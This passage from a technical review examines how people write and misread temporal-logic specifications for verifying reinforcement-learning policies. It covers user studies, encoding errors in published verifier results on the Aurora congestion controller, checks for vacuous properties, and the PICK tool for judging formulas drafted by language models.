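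| Pattern | Wording | Mountain Car example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | a never occurs | wall never occurs |
| Existence | a occurs | flag occurs |
| Bounded existence | a occurs at most n times | wall occurs at most 1 times |
| Precedence | a precedes b | left_slope precedes flag |
| Response | a leads-to b | wall leads-to flag |

A scope sets the part of the trace where the pattern applies, which can be the whole trace, the part before or after an event, or the part between two events. For example, "before flag [wall never occurs]" forbids the car from touching the wall before it reaches the flag. In the usual translation, this doesn't require the car to reach the flag, so a reach-avoid property needs a second line, "flag occurs".

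Czepa and colleagues tested whether patterns help people write properties correctly. They randomly assigned 215 computer science students in Vienna to LTL, patterns or an event processing language. In the event language, a rule consists of queries on a stream of events, each of which changes the rule's status, for example from "satisfied" to "violated". The students had a week to prepare and could use notes. They then formalised rules about loans, surgery and building renovation. Three graders scored how much of the intended meaning each answer captured:

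| Participants | LTL | Event language | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| Students from either group with at least a year's work in industry | 31% | 44% | 49% |

LTL scored significantly lower than both alternatives in every row. Patterns clearly outperformed the event language only among bachelor's students. Even with patterns, the students captured only about half of the intended meaning. They also had little sense of how well they had done. The bachelor's students agreed that their answer was correct about as often with LTL (35%) as with patterns (37%).

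The paper also contains an error that resembles one in Greenman and colleagues' catalogue. It translates "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened" as ¬activity2 U activity1. If neither activity ever happens, the sentence is true but the formula is false, because "until" requires activity 1 to happen. The weak version of "until", W, would be correct.

Patterns also help with reading. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two experiments in which 216 participants read existing properties and decided whether a given verdict on a trace was correct, a task that tested their ability to predict behaviour. They understood patterns best, then the event language, then LTL.

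### When the English is misleading

A pattern looks like an ordinary sentence, but its formal definition may differ from what a reader assumes. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, investigated this for HanforPL, a pattern language for requirements that also covers timing. In HanforPL, the running rule could be:

*Globally, it is always the case that if crossing holds, then ¬left holds as well.*

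The researchers analysed answers from 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers whom they reached through their own contacts, including some in the car industry. For each of 17 patterns, participants judged whether each of four timing diagrams satisfied the requirement, so guessing would give a score of 50%. The 26 people with no training in HanforPL answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the 10 with some training answered 79% correctly, a difference that was not significant.

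These averages probably understate how well people read typical requirements, because Henkel and colleagues deliberately chose many edge cases. For "it is always the case that R holds", 99% of the answers were correct. A few phrases caused most of the trouble:

| Phrase | What the formal definition requires | Correct answers on this point |
|---|---|---|
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S may also be true when R is false | 64% |
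| "R holds after at most 2 seconds" | R stays true permanently from then on | 53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" | S may also be true at the same time as R | 47% |
| "once R becomes satisfied" | R switches from false to true, so being true at the start doesn't count | 11–17% |

The running rule uses the first phrase. About a third of the participants thought S being true without R violated the requirement. Someone who reads the rule this way would think a car violates it by *not* pushing left outside the region. Only one of the six people with little or no training in logic answered this question correctly. Across all questions, experience with formal logic correlated strongly with the score (r = 0.65), but experience in requirements engineering did not correlate significantly.

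Some of the confusion comes from the language, which uses "holds after at most" with two meanings. In one pattern, it means that R stays true permanently, but in a similar pattern that starts with "if", S only has to be true for some time. Participants interpreted the second meaning correctly about 90% of the time. Henkel and colleagues propose adding words such as "persistently" and "immediately" where the meaning requires them.

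A graphical interface is another way to hide the formulas. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool that turns users' choices into finite-trace LTL queries about how a learned policy drives among other cars. People without training in logic could generally form the queries and understand the results. Their mistakes had two main causes. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", which concerns the propositions rather than the logic. Others didn't understand the constraints on the agent's trace and mostly ignored them.

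### Judging whether a specification matches the intent

Before relying on a specification, someone has to consider everything it permits. Siu and colleagues tested this skill with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who don't move. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 combinations of a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL). They had to choose one of three answers:

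- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plans that satisfy it lose.

For example, a specification that sends blue to the flag but doesn't require it to return home is invalid for the last reason.

On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

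Participants did favour that answer. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly and misjudged those that allowed blue to lose. The second error is more dangerous for safety. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. They found a similar bias when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data on matching traces.

Participants saw the specifications as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation for the errors. The length and nesting of the formulas made no significant difference either, but all of the formulas were fairly short.

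Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who knew the subject well were very confident, and equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can interpret temporal-logic specifications. Three cited social-science research to support their approach. None tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

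### Does it help to work through examples?

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve people's judgement by making them produce example traces. In their game, blue has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Fifty-five people completed the experiment. Four of them only thought aloud, and the other 51 formed three groups:

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
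|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples required, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples required, with feedback on whether they satisfied the specification | 67% | 40 minutes |

People in the two example groups had to provide three winning traces that satisfied the specification to answer "valid", or one losing trace that satisfied it to answer "invalid". Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The differences between the groups were not significant, but each group had only 13 to 15 members after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

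The two requirements differ as evidence because one losing trace proves that a specification is invalid, while three winning traces don't prove that it is valid. In the group without feedback, people who got invalid specifications wrong were more likely to have provided traces that satisfied the specification. They understood the constraints well enough to find permitted behaviour, but overlooked the permitted behaviour that loses. One participant took a better approach and imagined a robot that was trying to get caught. A solver query also searches for a violation.

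The 65% in this study doesn't show that people did better than in Siu and colleagues' experiment, where they scored 45%. The two tests differed in several ways:

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |
| Questions per person | 30 | 10 |

When there were three answers to choose from, someone who recognised that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit. The games also differed, and Hurley and colleagues excluded people who gave up from their average. They found no significant difference between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards "valid" may depend on the task.

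Both experiments used a precisely defined goal, winning the game, so the researchers could grade the answers. A verifier could have checked the specifications against this goal automatically. Hurley and colleagues used winning as a substitute for aims that are hard to formalise, such as watching out for cyclists, and expect people to find those even harder to judge.

### Specifications written by AI

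When a language model writes the formula, users still have to judge whether it matches the original requirement. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that this is hard without expertise in formal methods. It proposes having the model explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula represents, and using a separate tool to draw the formula as a timeline. The explanations may not help, since Siu and colleagues found that putting formulas into English did not make people more accurate.

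User ratings can't replace a test of whether people read a specification correctly. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications of ordinary programs on a five-point scale. They rated those from an AI-based tool about as highly as the reference versions for helping readers understand the program and for capturing its purpose. But the students did not have to predict what a specification allows, and people can prefer a format without reading it more accurately, as they did in the capture-the-flag study.

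*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) has users judge example runs instead of formulas. A program keeps a large set of candidate formulas, shows the user a run that some of them accept and others reject, and discards those that conflict with the user's answer. In one example, a user accepts a run in which a robot picks up an object and delivers it at the next step, but rejects one in which both happen at the same step. The user then gives a hint, which becomes G (pickup → F deliver). On its own, this formula would accept the rejected run, because F ("eventually") includes the present step. The user's answers about the two runs provide the information missing from the hint.

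### How much applies to property languages based on Python?

None of these experiments used DRLP, DNNP or Vehicle. Yang and colleagues argue that DRLP is easier to read, but they did not test this with users. Some indirect evidence comes from three experiments by Kosar, Mernik and Carver (2012), which compared small languages designed for one domain with general-purpose languages. Programmers understood programs in the domain-specific languages more accurately and more quickly.

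That favours a dedicated property language over calls to a solver library from ordinary Python. But understanding what a program does is different from working out every behaviour a property permits. DRLP and DNNP also borrow notation from a language their users already know, and sometimes change the notation's meaning.

Electrum, a modelling language that Greenman and colleagues' students used, shows how familiar words can mislead. Its "next" operator was called `after`. One task was to write that a red light, whenever it is on, goes off for one step and then comes back on. A student wrote:

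```
always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)
```

This formula reads like reasonable English, with `after` connecting two events, but in Electrum `after` applied only to what followed it, and a space between two terms meant "and". The formula therefore required red to be both on and off in the same state, which is impossible, yet Electrum accepted it without an error. Greenman and colleagues later used the name `next_state` instead, which seemed to help, and the language's maintainers agreed to insert an automatic "and" only at line breaks.

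DRLP also joins lines with an automatic "and", so it follows the safer convention, but its `orange` loops, which look like ordinary `range` loops, could cause the same kind of trouble as `after`.

Other findings suggest where Python-like languages might help and where they probably won't:

- **Time steps.** Greenman and colleagues suggest that temporal logics could let writers refer to steps explicitly, because people often attach a condition to the wrong one. DRLP does this with `x[i]` and `x[i+1]`. This could prevent some mistakes with "next", although off-by-one errors would still be possible.
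- **Temporal operators.** A rule about a single decision doesn't need "until" or "eventually", so misconceptions about those operators don't apply.
- **Implication.** DNNP has `Implies` and Vehicle has `=>`. Readers could misunderstand both in the same way as "if R holds, then S holds as well". DRLP puts the condition and the demand in separate segments, but nobody has shown that this prevents the mistake.
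- **Intent.** Familiar syntax may make a property easier to write, but the reader still has to think of the bad behaviour that it permits. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, changing the format did not make people better at this.

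## How do wrongly written properties arise, and how are they caught?

A solver checks the query as written, even if the query doesn't express the property the writer intended. A proof of a wrongly written property looks like any other proof, so the mistake can stay hidden for a long time.

### Two verdicts on Aurora

Two tools gave opposite results on a liveness property of Aurora, the learned policy that adjusts how fast a sender transmits data. The property is that Aurora should eventually lower its rate if heavy loss continues on a connection with a small buffer. Packets cannot queue for long in a small buffer, so even when the sender is much too fast, latency stays close to its minimum and the excess packets are dropped.

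*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* puts numbers on this. Aurora's input contains the last ten measurements of three quantities, and a state is "not good" if it meets four conditions:

- all ten latency gradients, which show whether latency is rising or falling, are between −0.01 and 0.01;
- all ten latency ratios, which compare latency with the lowest value so far, are between 1.00 and 1.01;
- all ten sending ratios, the number of packets sent for each one that arrives, are at least 2;
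- the output is zero or positive, so Aurora keeps or raises its rate.

| Tool | What it searched for | Sending ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| whiRL | A loop of states that are not good | At least 2 | No violation up to depth 8 |
| whiRL 2.0 | Five states in a row that are not good | At least 2 | Proved for runs of any length |
| Reinfier | A sequence of different states that are not good | 2 to 100 | Falsified |

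Yang and colleagues, who developed Reinfier, told whiRL's developers about the discrepancy and report that the developers confirmed a mistake in their papers. Yang and colleagues blame an incorrect encoding of the property but don't specify which constraint was wrong.

The different limits on the sending ratio cannot explain the disagreement, because a violation with ratios up to 100 is also a violation without an upper limit. The depth might explain part of it. Reinfier's search starts at depth 1, where a single wrong decision is enough to falsify the property. whiRL had already found such a decision when it refuted a stricter safety property, that Aurora must lower its rate at once. That finding is compatible with whiRL 2.0's verdict that Aurora never makes five such decisions in a row. The published comparison gives only the verdicts, so the two tools may have run different checks, in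 addition to whatever mistake whiRL's developers confirmed. Reinfier also found the same breakpoint, a sending ratio of 50.11, for the safety and liveness versions, as expected if both checks stopped at depth 1.

The breakpoint of 50.11 may depend on the limits the writer set. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora and found that some of them violated the safety requirement only when the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. The upper limit in Yang and colleagues' search was 100, almost exactly twice 50.11. If their network was of this kind, an upper limit of 1,000 would have moved the breakpoint to about 500. Such a network would respond correctly to steady loss, however heavy, and fail only when the loss fluctuates, as it did in whiRL's counterexample.

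### What does the case show about syntax?

Yang and colleagues cite the Aurora case as an argument for concise syntax. The case shows that encoding errors reach published papers, but it doesn't show that DRLP would have prevented this one. The error was discovered because a second group wrote the property again and used a different tool.

A worked example in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* gives Yang and colleagues better support. It unrolls a toy network with two inputs to depth 3, which gives six inputs, x₁ to x₆. The first state is (x₁, x₂) and the second is (x₃, x₄). After a positive output, each input should rise by at most 0.5 from one state to the next. The printed constraint is:

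xᵢ + ½ ≥ xᵢ₊₁ ≥ xᵢ, for i = 1 and 2

For i = 1, this compares x₁ with x₂, two features of the same state. A correct constraint would compare x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. DRLP's sample safety script contains almost the same line, but it is correct there because `x[i]` stands for the whole state at step i. A notation with built-in time steps can prevent this kind of mistake.

A property can be wrong because it contains a wrong number. Yang and colleagues' table of benchmark properties gives the safe range for two variables of the Tora task as 1.50 to 1.50, presumably because a minus sign is missing. One of these variables starts between −0.77 and −0.75, so every policy would violate the printed property at the first step.

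### Wanted behaviour or its violation?

DRLP and DNNP properties state the wanted behaviour, while VNN-LIB and whiRL queries describe a violation. Mixing up the two is a polarity error.

The two whiRL papers give opposite output conditions for the same Aurora property. The original paper lists "the DNN's output is not negative" among the conditions for a violation. The appendix of Amir and colleagues' paper lists the same input conditions but ends with "output < 0", which is the desired behaviour. A solver query copied from the appendix would search for runs in which Aurora behaves well.

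Marzari and colleagues have a similar problem in their survey. They define a set Y of unsafe outputs, and a policy violates the property if some input in the specified region leads to an output in Y. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead and must not drive forward. The scores for forward, left and right are y₀, y₁ and y₂. The survey then defines Y as max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which means that the robot turns. Applied literally, the definition gives the wrong verdict in both of these cases:

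| Scores for forward, left and right | What the robot does | In Y? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 | Turns left | Yes | Violation |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | Drives into the obstacle | No | No violation |

The survey's description in words is correct, and defining Y as y₀ ≥ max(y₁, y₂) would fix the example.

Its definition for reachability methods has a related fault. These methods compute a set that contains every output the policy can produce, and the definition counts a violation exactly when this whole set lies inside Y. If Y contains the unsafe outputs, a policy that drives forward in only some of the states is reported as having no violation. The tool should instead check that the computed set and Y share no outputs, which proves safety.

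An easy way to catch polarity errors is to test the property on trivial policies first. For the running rule, a policy that always pushes left must fail and one that always pushes right must pass. If the polarity is wrong, the always-right policy fails.

### Properties that every policy satisfies

A property is vacuous if nothing can meet its precondition. It is then true of every policy, and a solver will usually prove it quickly.

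One of Yang and colleagues' intuitiveness tests for Aurora would be vacuous as printed. It checks whether higher latency makes Aurora more likely to lower its rate. The test restricts the latency ratio to the interval [var, 1.01] and searches for a breakpoint with var between 1 and 100. The interval is empty for every var above 1.01, which is nearly the whole search range. Reinfier would prove the property for all these values, so the breakpoint could not be higher than about 1.01, but the paper reports 98.07. The upper limit was probably 100 in the actual run, as it is in a related property in the same paper, and the 1.01 is probably a typesetting slip.

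A breakpoint search is especially prone to this problem, because an empty region at one end guarantees a change of verdict. Suppose someone replaces the lowest velocity in the running rule with a variable v and searches from 0.03 to 0.10, while the upper bound stays at 0.07. The region is empty when v is above 0.07, so even for a policy that always pushes left, the search would report a breakpoint at about 0.07, wrongly suggesting that the policy behaves well from that speed upward.

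A precondition can also be satisfiable at one depth and impossible at another. Suppose a query requires the car to be in the running rule's region at every step. The region is 0.2 wide and the car must move at least 0.03 per step, so it can be there for at most seven states in a row. At depth 8, no run can meet the precondition, so every policy passes. The ban on repeated states in Yang and colleagues' liveness formula likewise lets a stuck policy pass.

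### Checks on a finished property

To test whether the precondition can be met, the writer removes the requirement on the output and runs the rest of the query. In the VNN-LIB version of the running rule, this means deleting the last two assertions. The answer should be `sat`, with an example such as a position of −0.5 and a velocity of 0.05. If it is `unsat`, the property is vacuous. A property over several steps needs this test at every depth. The test shows only that the conditions don't contradict each other, not that the car can reach the state in an episode. Running the same test on the wanted output would reveal a requirement that no output can meet.

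**Replaying a counterexample in the simulator shows whether it can happen.** The query in the section on unrolling searches for two pushes to the left in a row and replaces the slope of the hill with a range. The solver might return a first state with position −0.5 and velocity 0.05, and a second with position −0.4518 and velocity 0.0482. In the simulator, a push to the left from the first state leads to a position of about −0.4512 and a velocity of 0.0488. The solver's second state is therefore impossible, but the policy may still push left in the real one, and then the violation is genuine. If the replay shows that the run is possible and it looks reasonable, the property is probably wrong rather than the policy.

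A proof comes with no run to replay, so replay cannot catch a false proof and could not have exposed whiRL's mistake on Aurora.

A writer can check a property by deliberately altering it and seeing whether the verdict changes as expected. The altered property is called a mutant, and the writer can predict its verdict if the policy is well understood. For example, the toy policy that always pushes in the direction of travel satisfies the running rule. It should fail if the rule forbids pushing right instead of left, or if the region includes negative velocities, where the policy pushes left. If the verdict doesn't change, the altered part may have no effect on the query.

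A writer can catch a wrong formula by looking at traces that satisfy it and traces that violate it, both of which a tool can generate. The violating traces matter because they show the boundary between what the formula allows and what it forbids. If the writer of crossing → ¬left sees an accepted trace in which the car pushes left during a fast crossing, the missing "always" becomes obvious.

One way to catch a wrongly written property is to have two people write the same requirement separately, then use a solver to search for a case that one version allows and the other forbids. For the Aurora property, the solver could return a state with a sending ratio of 150, which is inside whiRL's region but outside Reinfier's. Someone then has to decide which version is right. Reinfier supports sending a single version to several verifiers, but this catches faults in the verifiers, not in the property,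 since they all receive the same text. Two versions can also share a mistake if both writers misread the same English sentence.

### Properties drafted by language models

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, gives an example of a language model writing an incorrect regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. In September 2025, GPT-5 was asked for a pattern that recognises dates in the form dd-mm-yyyy. It produced one that puts the month first, so it accepts 12-31-2026 and rejects 31-12-2026. A follow-up request to accept only valid dates produced a four-line pattern that accepts the string "05" as a complete date because of a misplaced "or".

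Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but Prasad and colleagues argue that human judgement will still be needed because requests are often ambiguous. For example, "The policy must not push left while the car crosses the valley floor fast" doesn't define "fast", so a model has to choose a number, and several choices are reasonable.

Asking another model to check the formula doesn't solve this either. Both models may have learned the same misconception about the logic from human writers, and neither can detect that the user asked for the wrong thing. Prasad and colleagues find that almost no existing translation tools involve people in the check. The two exceptions they know of ask users to judge parts of formulas instead of concrete examples.

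### Voting on traces instead of reading formulas

Their own tool, PICK, asks users to judge examples. For temporal logic, it works like this:

1. The user describes the requirement in English.
2. One or more language models propose several formulas, usually about four. The tool can also work with mutants based on known misconceptions.
3. PICK finds traces that some of the formulas allow and others forbid, and shows them in pairs.
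4. The user accepts or rejects each trace, or answers "unsure".
5. PICK converts the answers into votes on the formulas and repeats the process until one formula or none is left.

When the user accepts a trace, every formula that allows it gets an upvote and every formula that forbids it gets a downvote. When the user rejects a trace, the formulas that allow it get a downvote, but those that forbid it get no vote, so a formula can't win just because the user rejected everything else. Two downvotes normally eliminate a formula, so one careless answer doesn't decide the outcome.

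Suppose a model proposes four formulas for the running rule:

- A: G (crossing → ¬left)
- B: crossing → ¬left
- C: G (crossing ∧ ¬left)
- D: G (crossing → X ¬left)

| Trace | Formulas that allow it | User | New downvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes left early on, then right all the way to the flag | A, B, D | Accepts | C |
| Pushes left only at the first step of a fast crossing | B, D | Rejects | B, D |
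| Pushes left right after a fast crossing, but not during it | A, B | Accepts | C, D |
| Pushes left throughout a fast crossing | B | Rejects | B |

Only A, the correct formula, has fewer than two downvotes. The user never had to know what G or X means.

If the user eliminates every formula, either none of the model's formulas was suitable or the user's answers were inconsistent. The user can then revise the description, and PICK applies the earlier answers to the new formulas.

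PICK needs a language in which a tool can combine and negate formulas, decide whether two formulas are equivalent, and generate examples. LTL meets these requirements. Rules about single decisions, written as linear inequalities, should meet them too, and each example to judge would be a state and an action. Prasad and colleagues did not test such rules.

### How well does PICK work?

The LTL study had 50 online participants who had programming experience and some familiarity with Boolean logic but were not assumed to know LTL. They saw traces of coloured lights and no formulas. The study did not use a language model. The candidate formulas were the correct one and the wrong ones that LTL-trained people had written in the two earlier studies by Greenman and colleagues. The results of those earlier studies served as the comparison.

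| Requirement | Candidates | PICK users compared with trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Red is on in exactly one state | 9 | More accurate than both earlier groups |
| Red is on for zero or more states, then goes off for good | 7 | No significant difference |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | No significant difference |

Across the three problems, PICK users got 56% right, compared with 43% and 44% in the earlier studies. Their clearest advantage was on "exactly once", which had misled even researchers in those studies. On "goes off for good", the data ruled out PICK users doing more than ten percentage points worse than one of the earlier groups, but not the other. On the red-and-blue problem, the data ruled this out for neither group.

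The comparison favours PICK in one respect, because the correct formula was always among its candidates, while the trained people had to write one from scratch. A language model might not supply the correct formula. Even with it always available, 44% of the PICK users' answers were wrong. Users who reached the correct formula needed a median of 8 to 16 judgements per problem, a moderate effort.

Prasad and colleagues also tested PICK on regular expressions and on access-control policies, which define who may do what with which document or device. These tests had proper control groups, whose members simply chose from the list of candidates. Each group had 50 people:

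| Task | Chose from the list | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

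PICK users scored higher in every row, although the differences were not significant for variable names or for servers and firewalls. The dates task is the most relevant to language models, because every candidate was wrong. Most PICK users eliminated all the candidates, while most people in the control group picked one or were unsure. Experience helped little, since none of the thirteen control group members who regularly used regular expressions got both the a-and-b task and the dates task right.

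When PICK users made a mistake on access-control policies, they were more likely than the control group to end up with no policy. For a safety property, this is better than ending up with a wrong one, because the user at least knows that something is wrong.

PICK's traces can also fail to reveal some mistakes. They show whether `crossing` is true at each step, not whether 0.03 is a sensible threshold for it. The LTL version uses infinite traces, so a formula chosen with them may mean something else on a finite episode. While several candidates remain, the tool chooses traces on which they disagree, so it does not search for dangerous behaviour that all of them permit, and people tend to overlook such behaviour on their own.
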